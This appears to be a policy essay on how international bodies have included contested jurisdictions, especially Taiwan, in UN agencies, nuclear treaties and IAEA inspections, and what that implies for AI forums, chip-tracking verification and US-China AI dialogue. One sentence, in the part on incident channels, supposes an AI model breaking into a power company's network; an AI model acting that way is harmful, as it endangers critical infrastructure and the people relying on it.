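The UN General Assembly has granted and expanded Palestine's observer status by vote over five decades. In 1974 it invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to take part as an observer. In 1998 it let the Palestinian delegation speak in the annual general debate and co-sponsor resolutions on Middle East issues. In 2012 it made Palestine a non-member observer state, by 138 votes to 9 with 41 abstentions.

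Full UN membership for Palestine needs the approval of the Security Council, where the United States vetoed it in April 2024. Three weeks later the General Assembly voted 143 to 9 to expand Palestine's rights as an observer. Palestinian delegates now sit among the members in alphabetical order and can introduce proposals in their own name, but they still cannot vote or stand for election to bodies such as the Security Council. The resolution states that these rights are exceptional and set no precedent, which made it easier for governments with territorial disputes of their own to vote in favour.

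US law gives UN agencies a financial reason not to give contested applicants more than observer status. In 1989 the PLO applied to join WHO as a state. US Secretary of State James Baker said he would recommend ending contributions to any international organisation that raised the PLO's status, and WHO's members postponed the application. Congress then wrote the threat into law with a 1990 act that forbids funding for any UN agency that gives the PLO the same standing as a member state. A 1994 act forbids contributions to any UN affiliate that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood.

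UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, triggered these laws in October 2011 by admitting Palestine, by 107 votes to 14. The United States, which paid 22 percent of UNESCO's budget, immediately withheld a payment of about 60 million dollars, and UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. The United States lost its vote there in 2013 over unpaid dues, left at the end of 2018, and returned in 2023 after Congress allowed an exception. It is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

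The agency therefore bears the cost of admitting Palestine as a member, and can avoid it by offering observer status. The threat of losing US contributions also limits how far an observer's rights can grow, because at some point they would give it the same standing as a member. But the deterrent weakens when the United States leaves an agency, since it then has no contributions to withhold.

Palestine's position differs from Taiwan's because Palestine has majority support, and a majority can give an observer rights that no official can cancel by failing to send a letter. A standing rule in a UN body would probably do little for Taiwan, because the governments that would have to adopt it are the same ones that reject Taiwan's invitation each May.

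### Guest contributions at Pax Silica

Taiwan has less than member status in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, even though China has no vote there. The day before the founding meeting in Washington in December 2025, the State Department published a list of participants and guest contributors that left Taiwan out. The Taipei Times reported that a later fact sheet credited Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development with "guest contributions". Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the meeting, then said that Taiwan had been "at the table" in the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors.

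Helberg said that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei. When asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he said he wanted room to hold sensitive conversations bilaterally. Duplication cannot be the whole reason, since Washington also holds economic talks with Japan and South Korea, and both signed the founding declaration. Washington probably also wanted to avoid listing Taiwan beside recognised states as a signatory.

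The bilateral dialogue produced the joint statement of January 2026, in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles. According to Focus Taiwan, the statement did not address whether Taiwan would sign the declaration. In June, Taiwan's deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, attended the second summit, where Taiwan was a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026). The European Union, which had also been a guest in December, signed the declaration the week of the June summit. Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, up from seven at the launch.

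Taiwan has become more visible without gaining clear rights. In December 2025 Washington had to correct the impression that Taiwan was absent, and six months later a deputy minister attended openly. The U.S. Department of State's *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 3*, a funding notice, lists Taiwan among 21 "Priority Countries and Economies". As in APEC, the word "Economies" allows Taiwan to be included without being called a country.

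On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. Taiwan is not among the signatories listed in The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). This is weak evidence of a snub, because Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union did not sign either. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on subjects including supply chains, AI adoption and technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Who may join these groups matters more than who signed the declaration. If only signatories can join, Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced chips, would have to follow the groups' work through its bilateral talks with Washington.

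The US government decides what Taiwan may attend. A future administration seeking a deal with Beijing could stop inviting Taiwan without consulting anyone, as quietly as the WHO did.

### Observer seats for AI forums

Observer seats suit forums that mainly exchange information, but not agreements that limit computing power. Observers take on no duties, and the point of including Taiwan in such an agreement would be to bind its chip makers.

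The evaluation network is the best candidate. A Taiwanese laboratory could contribute test results without voting, and China was not among the founding members who could have objected. Pax Silica could improve its present arrangement just by writing down what non-signatory participants receive, such as documents and a place in the working groups.

Guest invitations are harder to arrange at the AI summits, because a host that invited Taiwan would risk losing China, and most hosts would rather have China. In the UN's Global Dialogue, Taiwan would need majority support, which it lacks. An observer would make no sense in the US–China incident channel, which exists so that the two governments can talk privately.

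Where a forum creates such seats, a fixed term would protect them better than yearly invitations. If Chan's 2016 letter had covered three Assemblies, Taiwan would have kept its place until 2018 unless Beijing persuaded WHO to cancel the invitation. For an AI forum, a five-year term would outlast a four-year presidential term in either Washington or Taipei. The drawback is that opponents would know the expiry date in advance and could prepare for it.

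A standing rule can go further by changing what happens when members disagree. In a body that works by consensus, one government can block an invitation. The rule could instead renew an observer's place automatically unless all members agree to end it, so one friendly government could keep the observer in. It would need an exception for serious breaches, because laboratories are unlikely to share test results with an observer that can't be removed for leaking them.

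WHO has given one observer this kind of security. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, attended the Assembly for decades by custom and invitation. In 2021 members adopted, without opposition, a resolution that formally recognised it as a non-member state observer.

Beijing would object to any such rule for Taiwan. It probably accepted the 2009 letter because it could prevent the next one, and it would have been much less willing to accept a seat it could not later block. As with full membership, founders who want to protect Taiwan's place would have to settle the rule before China joins, which may make China less likely to join. If they want China in from the start, yearly invitations may be all they can get for Taiwan. They should then set up any channel for urgent warnings under a separate agreement, as WHO did in 2009, so that losing the seat does not also cut off the warnings.

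## Nuclear treaties and inspections without recognition

Some agreements have to bind a contested jurisdiction, which an observer seat cannot do. For example, in the 1960s governments wanted both German governments and the government in Taipei to accept limits on nuclear weapons, but disagreed about which of the three were legitimate. Since the end of 1971, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan without treating it as a member or a state.

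### Who decides what counts as a state

A treaty's depositary checks that each signature or ratification it receives is in proper form and notifies the other parties. This work is clerical until a disputed government submits a document. If the treaty is open to "all States", the official who accepts or refuses the document has to take a position on whether the sender is a state.

The UN Secretary-General is the depositary of hundreds of treaties, but several Secretaries-General have said they had no authority to decide whether a contested territory is a state. According to a handbook by UN lawyers on the closing clauses of treaties, the General Assembly agreed in December 1973 that the Secretary-General should follow the Assembly's practice and ask for its opinion in doubtful cases. The Assembly had given such guidance on Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam a month earlier. For Taiwan, the Secretary-General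 relies on Resolution 2758 and does not accept treaty documents from what the handbook calls "the Taiwan Province of China".

The other standard answer is the "Vienna formula", under which the depositary relies on other bodies' decisions instead of judging for itself whether an entity is a state. A treaty with this clause is open to members of the UN, its specialised agencies or the IAEA, to parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and to any other state that the General Assembly invites. During the Cold War the formula excluded East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. According to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999), some entities that otherwise appeared to be states could not join the UN because a permanent member of the Security Council opposed them.

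Kosovo now qualifies under the Vienna formula because it belongs to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Palestine has qualified since UNESCO admitted it in 2011, and the Secretary-General has also accepted its documents under the "all States" formula since the General Assembly's vote in 2012. Taiwan does not qualify under either formula.

When the rule for joining a treaty depends on membership in an organization, disputes about membership also affect who can join. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, claimed to continue the UN membership of the larger Yugoslavia that had broken apart. On that basis it signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and ratified it in 1997, and the Secretary-General accepted both. In 2000 it dropped its claim and joined the UN as a new member. The Secretary-General then treated its signature and ratification as void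 because it had not been a member when it made them, so it had to join the convention again in 2001.

An AI treaty meant to include Taiwan would therefore need a depositary other than the UN Secretary-General. Its drafters could not add a friendlier government as co-depositary, because the Secretary-General's rules have forbidden him to share the role since 2001.

### Three capitals for one treaty

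The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it, opened it to all states, and made all three governments depositaries. A government needed to sign in only one of the three capitals, so it could choose one that would receive it. Each depositary kept its own list. The UK government still publishes its *UK Depositary Status List*, which covers only the states that signed, ratified or joined in London.

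East Germany signed the test-ban treaty in Moscow. When the Soviet Union sent Britain a list of the countries that had signed there, Britain replied that it could not accept the notification about East Germany, which it did not recognise as a sovereign state, according to the Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963). President Kennedy told the US Senate that a regime's adherence to the treaty in no way meant that the United States recognised that regime.

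West Germany hesitated for eleven days, then signed in all three capitals on 19 August and declared that it still refused to recognise East Germany. NZPA-Reuter's *W. Germany Signs Pact* describes the ceremony in Moscow, where the West German envoy broke with custom by declining to make a speech. Dahomey, now Benin, attached a declaration that its signature should not be taken as de facto recognition of other signatories.

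Taipei signed as the Republic of China on 23 August 1963 and ratified the following May. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Moscow as the place of signature. This is probably a mistake, because the record it quotes comes from the American depositary and the Soviet Union recognised Beijing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, has the same three depositaries. East Germany signed it in Moscow, and Taipei signed it in Washington.

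In September 1972 Beijing told the UN Secretary-General that everything the "Chiang Kai-shek clique" in Taipei had signed in China's name since 1 October 1949 was "illegal and null and void", in a message that the United Nations circulated. When it joined the NPT in 1992, it said the same of Taipei's signature of that treaty. By contrast, the United States regards "the authorities on Taiwan" as bound by the treaties, according to its treaty records, which also note that those authorities say they will continue to abide by them.

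The three-capital method worked because the treaties mainly required governments to refrain from something. Britain and East Germany had no agreed legal relationship under the test ban, but this did little harm because East Germany could comply without any contact with London. Inspections are harder to arrange without such a relationship, since one government has to admit people whom another has sent or approved.

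The politics of 1963 were also unusually favourable. Moscow brought in East Germany and Washington brought in Taipei, so each benefited from the other's tolerance. Beijing denounced the test ban and took no part in negotiating it. Beijing would probably insist on being a depositary of any AI treaty that limited Chinese companies, and it wants to keep Taipei off the list of signatories more than it wants to add any excluded partner of its own. The method therefore suits a treaty that other governments write first and China joins later.

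### The AI convention's closed list

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, avoided the statehood question in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law by naming who could sign. The depositary only has to check a name against the list. The convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, the eligible signatories are its members, the European Union, and eleven other participants in the drafting: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

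The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may invite other non-member states to join only after the convention is in force, and only if all the parties consent. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records signatures from Canada and Japan in February 2025 and ratification by the EU on 15 May 2026.

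With a closed list, the argument over who may join happens earlier, when states decide whom to invite to the negotiations. Taiwan did not take part in them, and because the accession clause admits only states, it could join later only if every party were willing to call it a state. Israel signed on the first day, and if it ratified, Palestine would need its consent to join. China would also need an invitation, although its statehood is not in dispute.

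The method could still help Taiwan in a treaty with different drafters, because a list can name participants that are not states. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was open to Namibia, which South Africa then controlled, through a council the UN had set up to represent it. An AI treaty could list Taiwan under its WTO name as an original participant, so the depositary would not have to decide whether it was eligible. The founders would have to agree on the list before China had a say in it.

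### Inspections in Taiwan after 1971

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, check that nuclear material in civilian use does not end up in weapons. Governments report how much they hold, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. The Republic of China was a founding member of the agency, and its reactors were already covered by agreements with the agency when the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758 in October 1971.

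Taiwan's most important safeguards agreement was a three-way agreement of 1964 between the IAEA, Taipei and Washington. It rested on a 1955 agreement under which the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear technology. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) shows that the three parties signed a replacement in Vienna on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN General Assembly voted to give China's seat to Beijing. Three days later, the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted a Romanian resolution that gave China's place in the agency to Beijing. The IAEA also had a separate agreement with Taipei for a research reactor supplied by Canada, published as *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969).

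Under the three-way agreement of 1971, the agency keeps an inventory of what it must monitor in Taiwan, starting with equipment, facilities and nuclear material from the United States. If a Taiwanese laboratory holds American uranium, the whole facility is listed while the uranium is there. Uranium from another country is added if a reactor on the list uses it. Plutonium from such a reactor is subject to safeguards from the moment it forms. Taipei and Washington normally have to report each transfer jointly within two weeks of its arrival, and the agency sends both of them the full inventory every year.

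Taipei promises not to use anything on its inventory for a military purpose. Washington makes the same promise about material it receives back from Taiwan, and suspends its own right to inspect the items that the agency is watching. The agency promises to apply its safeguards "so far as it is able". If it finds that it can no longer apply them, the affected items come off the inventory, and the agency may give Washington the information needed to exercise its own rights. The United States is therefore the fallback inspector, which was valuable when nobody knew whether the agency would stay in Taiwan.

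That question came up within a year. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, said he would feel obliged to inspect the Canadian reactor unless the Board or the General Conference cancelled the agreements, according to Popescu (1972) in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*. Neither body cancelled them, and inspectors went to the reactor in October 1972. An agency official told the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) that they had found nothing worrying, but that within two or three years the reactor might let Taiwan make 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium annually. The agency's rule of thumb is that eight kilograms may be enough for a bomb.

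Beijing told Canadian diplomats that it would accept no further contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections, according to Aninoiu (1972), *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu*. Romania thought the inspection violated the 1971 resolution, which it had sponsored. But its embassy advised against raising the matter before the Board, because China seemed uninterested in joining the agency. The agency's secretariat also believed that stopping the inspections would not persuade China to join.

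The secretariat argued that the Board's resolution had settled who represented China in the agency, and that the safeguards agreements with Taipei were still valid. This narrow legal argument required the secretariat to decide only whether anyone had ended the agreements, not what kind of entity Taipei was. The secretariat might have found a new agreement with Taipei much harder to defend.

### Inspectors and American leverage

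Inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from working towards a weapon. In the early 1970s the agency's inspector general, Rudolf Rometsch, told American diplomats he was worried by reports that Taipei was trying to buy a French pilot plant for separating plutonium, according to the US State Department's *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*. Taiwan's nuclear officials later acknowledged some experiments, and in 2004 one told the Taipei Times that the work had concerned reactor fuel and had ended in the late 1970s, when President Jimmy Carter intervened. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States, and Washington pressed Taipei into shutting down the Canadian reactor.

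American pressure worked because Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and defence. The agency's inspectors could find discrepancies, but its strongest sanctions were to report a violation and withhold help, whereas Washington could leave Taiwan's power stations without fuel.

The arrangement also continued after the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act that year to keep existing agreements with Taipei in force. In 2014 the White House sent Congress a new nuclear cooperation agreement with "the authorities on Taiwan". It has no end date, though either side may leave on a year's notice. The three-way agreement lasts as long as the American one or any successor, so it now has no end date either.

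Any party may leave the three-way agreement on six months' notice, but safeguards continue on plutonium that Taiwan has already produced. This exception prevents a government from accumulating dangerous material under inspection and then withdrawing to escape the safeguards.

The agency later obtained stricter measures without a new treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and in 1997 the Board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and access to more places. States accept it by concluding a protocol with the agency, but Taiwan's nuclear regulator accepted the same measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The commission has also kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's representative office in Vienna since 1995, and says it cooperates with unannounced inspections.

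### "And Taiwan, China"

The wording of the IAEA's annual findings has to cover Taiwan without counting it as a state. In the *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency's staff concluded that all nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities" in 74 states. This is the best finding the agency gives, and it requires both full safeguards and the stricter measures. The statement lists the 74 states by name without Taiwan, but a footnote to the number adds "And Taiwan, China", which extends the conclusion to Taiwan. Under a second footnote, the names in the report imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory.

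The IAEA was still using the formula in August 2025. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements, again with the footnote. In June 2026 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, welcomed the agency's most favourable conclusion for 75 states without mentioning Taiwan, but this does not suggest a change, because the agency leaves Taiwan out of that number.

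The wording is less neutral than the saving clause implies, since "Taiwan, China" is one of the names that present Taiwan as part of China. The agency is also inconsistent, as the agreement names "the Government of the Republic of China" but the agency's website files it under "China". Taipei has put up with this because it needs the inspectors' findings to reassure its neighbours and suppliers. It has no vote on the agency's rules or budget, and nobody from Taiwan sits on the Board that would judge it if inspectors found a violation.

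Beijing joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and has had a seat on its Board ever since, according to the agency's *Country Factsheets*. The inspections in Taiwan continued. China most likely tolerates them because it has a strong interest in knowing that Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and the inspections serve that interest better than a legal victory over the 1971 agreement would. It also gets reports that call the place "Taiwan, China".

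### Taiwan in plans to verify AI limits

Researchers who design limits on AI training usually propose counting chips, because few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of relevant factories at fewer than 20, and recommends tracking chips continuously from production because a government could hide a data centre.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes a more detailed scheme in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. Governments would normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the scheme, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. The scheme relies on a few companies dominating the industry. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, makes almost all advanced logic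 chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

In arguing for tracking, both papers mention TSMC but not the government that would have to let the inspectors in. This omission could undermine the scheme. If Taiwan were outside the agreement, the rule on equipment would stop ASML from supplying TSMC. If a dispute over Taipei's status kept inspectors out of the factories, the rule on untracked production would halt the world's main supply of AI chips. Beijing could then halt production just by objecting to the terms of inspectors' entry, so negotiators would have to settle those terms before any such rule took effect.

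The fullest draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does address Taiwan. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Groups of more than 16 top-end processors (16 cost about half a million dollars in 2025) could operate only at monitored sites. Taiwan would adhere by a declaration and accept inspections. The proposal treats Taiwan as never having signed the NPT, although Taipei signed it as the Republic of China in 1968.

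A declaration has the advantage that no depositary needs to accept it. Taipei could publish its commitment, Washington could rely on it, and Beijing could ignore it, which is close to what has happened with the NPT since 1979. But Taipei could withdraw a declaration by itself, and the other governments would have no agreed procedure if it broke its commitment. In the nuclear case, the three-way agreement provides that procedure.

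Taiwan would also have little influence over a treaty designed this way. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, then adds other states that have power or "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan has as much of that leverage as anyone, but Beijing would hold one of the two votes on whether it counted as a state.

### A three-way agreement for chip records

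Taiwan, the United States and an international inspection body could adapt the 1971 agreement to chips. Representative offices could sign for Taiwan and the United States, as they do for other agreements between the two governments.

| Party | Main duty in the 1971 nuclear agreement | Possible duty in a chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's authorities | Keep listed items out of military use and cooperate with inspectors | Make chipmakers record every AI processor above a set performance, and let them ship only to registered sites |
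| United States | Report transfers jointly with Taipei, and resume its own checks if the agency cannot do them | Report arrivals at American data centres, and use its own export controls if inspections in Taiwan stop |
| International body | Keep the inventory, inspect, and report violations | Keep the register, compare factory records with arrivals, and report missing chips to every member, China included |

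The body would list each processor by serial number when it left the packaging plant and remove it from the list only after an inspector confirmed its destruction. As with plutonium, the duty to account for existing chips would continue after the agreement ended. The body could report on "all members" and include Taiwan in a footnote. Beijing would then receive the totals it needed without signing anything with Taipei.

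The parallel fails on enforcement. The United States supplied most of Taiwan's nuclear material, so Washington could punish a violation by cutting off the fuel. With chips, Taiwan is the supplier and American companies are the main customers. If they stopped buying, Nvidia and the data centres that need its processors would suffer at least as much as TSMC.

Washington has other means of pressure. Taiwan's chip factories need American design software and manufacturing equipment, and US export rules already apply to foreign-made chips that depend on them. ASML's machines give the Dutch government similar influence. But a factory depends less on new equipment from day to day than a reactor does on fuel, because the factory can keep producing for some time with the machines it has.

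Trust is a bigger difficulty. Taiwan was the party under suspicion in the nuclear agreement, and neither the United States nor China wanted it to have a bomb. An AI treaty would limit the United States and China, and inspectors would need Taiwan's records mainly to find out how many chips each of them had. If the United States guaranteed those records, it would be vouching for evidence about its own purchases. China would have good reason to reject that, especially since Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and might be reluctant to expose an American violation.

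The inspection body would therefore have to check the American side as thoroughly as the Taiwanese side, using inspectors from countries that both rivals accept. A second guarantor, such as the Netherlands, could reduce the conflict of interest, although Beijing may see little difference between Washington and the Dutch government, which already restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China. China would also have to open its own factories, including those of SMIC. The nuclear precedent is a poor guide here, because the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT accept safeguards only at selected civilian facilities. An AI treaty could not exempt the strongest powers in this way, because its purpose would be to limit their training runs.

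TSMC's customers would also worry about trade secrets, because a register showing how many processors each company had ordered would reveal their investment plans to competitors. The body could keep the detailed records in Taiwan, let inspectors sample them there, and publish only national totals, but Beijing might not trust those totals.

When the IAEA's Board recognized Beijing in 1971, the agency also had existing agreements with Taipei that it could continue. No international body has a chip agreement with Taiwan, but Washington and Taipei could first agree between themselves on chip records, in a form that an international body could later take over, much as the IAEA took over the American inspections in 1964. China would then face an existing arrangement, as it did in 1972. But in 1972 China was outside the agency and did little to follow up its objections, whereas it would be a leading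 negotiator of an AI treaty and could refuse to sign unless the arrangement ended.

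## Nonbinding declarations and separately issued texts, from Helsinki to the AI summits

The safeguards agreement with Taiwan created legal duties, so officials had to decide whether it was still valid after 1971. The AI summits have produced only nonbinding declarations, which a government can endorse at little legal risk alongside a rival or a government it does not recognise. When diplomats have been unable to agree on common wording, they have stated their disagreement in the text or published separate versions.

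### Helsinki: thirty-five signatures and no treaty

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a conference to confirm Europe's postwar borders. Western governments wanted promises on human rights and on contact between East and West. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. They sat in alphabetical order of their countries' French names, which put Helmut Schmidt of West Germany next to Erich Honecker of East Germany, which West Germany still refused to treat as a foreign country.

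The Final Act makes clear that it is not a treaty. In its closing section, the signatories ask Finland to send the text to the UN Secretary-General and describe it as "not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the Charter". That article requires UN members to register their treaties and bars them from relying on an unregistered treaty before any UN body. Finland kept the original but had no ratifications to receive, so it never had to judge whether a signatory was a state.

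Soviet negotiators wanted the text to make frontiers permanent. The Final Act calls them "inviolable", which rules out attacks on them, and at West Germany's insistence it adds that states may change them "by peaceful means and by agreement". Schmidt could therefore sign without giving up the goal of reunification. A saving clause leaves the signatories' existing rights and treaties unaffected, which protected the rights that the four wartime allies still held over Berlin.

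Western governments handled one dispute outside the text of the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, which most Western governments had never accepted. A week before the signing, President Gerald Ford told Americans of East European descent that the United States had never recognised the annexation and would not do so at Helsinki. Other Western governments took the same position. Moscow did not have to agree to these statements, and the governments kept to them. When the three countries regained their independence in 1991, Washington treated them as states whose legal existence had never lapsed.

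The military commitments in the Helsinki Final Act grew stronger over the next decade, although early evidence supported Ford's critics, who thought he had accepted the borders Moscow wanted in exchange for empty promises. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to check whether the Soviet government kept its word on human rights, and the police arrested him the following February. But the signatories had also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how each was carrying out the text, and they kept meeting after that. In the Final Act they had voluntarily promised to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The 1986 Stockholm document, which was also not a treaty, lowered the threshold to 13,000 and provided for inspections that the host government could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the next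 year.

A political text can thus lead to intrusive commitments if governments keep meeting to compare promises with conduct, but making a text nonbinding does not settle whom to invite. The rules of the Helsinki conference required everyone to take part as "sovereign and independent States", which is why East Germany valued its seat.

### Shanghai: printing the disagreement

In October 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, took a draft communiqué to Beijing to prepare for Nixon's visit. Like most such drafts, it used general phrases to hide the disagreements. Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it. The two countries had fought each other in Korea, and Washington still recognised Taipei as the government of China, so a friendly text would have convinced nobody. Zhou proposed that each side state its own views and that a shared section list the few points of agreement.

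The Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972 sets out the Chinese and American positions on Taiwan in separate paragraphs. The Chinese side calls the People's Republic the sole legal government of China and Taiwan a province of China. The American side "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it, and "does not challenge that position". With "acknowledges", the United States reported this view without endorsing it. The description was roughly accurate for the two governments, because Taipei also claimed to rule all of China. It was less accurate for the people of Taiwan, who lived under martial law and could not safely argue for independence.

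This technique lets two governments publish a joint text even if they do not recognise each other. In principle neither needs the other's approval for its own paragraphs, but in practice each side bargained over the other's wording. Omissions mattered too. A late draft reaffirmed American defence commitments to Japan and South Korea but left out the defence treaty with Taipei. Marshall Green, a senior State Department official, saw that readers would conclude Washington had abandoned Taiwan, and Kissinger had to reopen the talks. The final version mentions none of the treaties.

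Translation later weakened the formula. The Chinese text of 1972 translated "acknowledges" as *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware". When the two governments opened diplomatic relations in 1979, the English version of their new communiqué kept "acknowledges", but the Chinese version used *chengren*, the usual word for recognising a government. Readers of the Chinese text could reasonably conclude that Washington had accepted the Chinese position, although Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that the United States went by the English word.

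Larger groups have used the same device. In November 2022 the G20, a forum of major economies that includes Russia, met in Bali nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The leaders' declaration says that "most members" strongly condemned the war and that there were "other views and different assessments". Russia could accept the text because it did not have to join the condemnation.

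No AI summit has yet used such wording for severe risks, though it would suit the subject. A declaration could state that some governments consider loss of control over AI systems an urgent danger and that others consider the evidence too weak to act on. This would be less rousing than a common position, but if the text named the governments, readers could see which view each one holds.

### September 2026: two announcements of one dialogue

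Governments can also avoid a joint document altogether. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day the White House published its account of the results, and Beijing released its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carries the full Chinese list. They match almost word for word, with these differences:

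| Element | White House | Beijing's English text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "The two countries established" it | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Each government's name comes first in its own version, following an old treaty custom called the alternat. A more notable difference is in the verbs, which present the dialogue as already existing in the American version and still to come in the Chinese one. But both versions refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments evidently regarded their earlier talks as part of the same process.

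Both versions state the same purpose, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and use the phrase "bilateral communication channel". Two offices writing independently would hardly have produced this, so negotiators must have agreed on a common English sentence and let each government fill in its own terms. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), neither the American fact sheet nor Beijing's sentence defines an incident.

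The name was the hardest part because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's list did not use the term. Asked about it by reporters, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term" (Xinhua, 2026, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*). Much like "acknowledges" in 1972, that answer neither accepted nor contradicted the American claim, so neither president lost face. Three days later Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House presented as the start of an era of super intelligence.

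The two names could still cause confusion. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, while the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An official who knew only the research meaning might think a channel for "SI incidents" excluded an ordinary model that had broken into a power company's network. The two governments could prevent this by defining incidents by the harm they cause, without naming the technology.

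Parallel texts are also easy to misread when one side leaves something out. After the May summit, the White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths, the metals that electronics and weapons depend on, but China's main account did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It is safest to count as agreed only what appears in both versions. The September passages on AI do appear in both, but in them the two sides promise only an exchange of views and a way to make contact.

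That may be all the method can support. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should stay a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. The White House seems to agree. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Almost any limit on training or computing power would need a single text, because if two versions gave different numbers, each side could follow the looser one.

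### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He described it in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

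A rule covering "any military decisions" is broader than one covering only major operations. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because a sailor would react too slowly. Only the broader rule would forbid this. Bessent's other phrase, "major military actions", suggests that he meant the narrower rule, but this can't be confirmed because no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The nearest Chinese phrase, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", with no mention of the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

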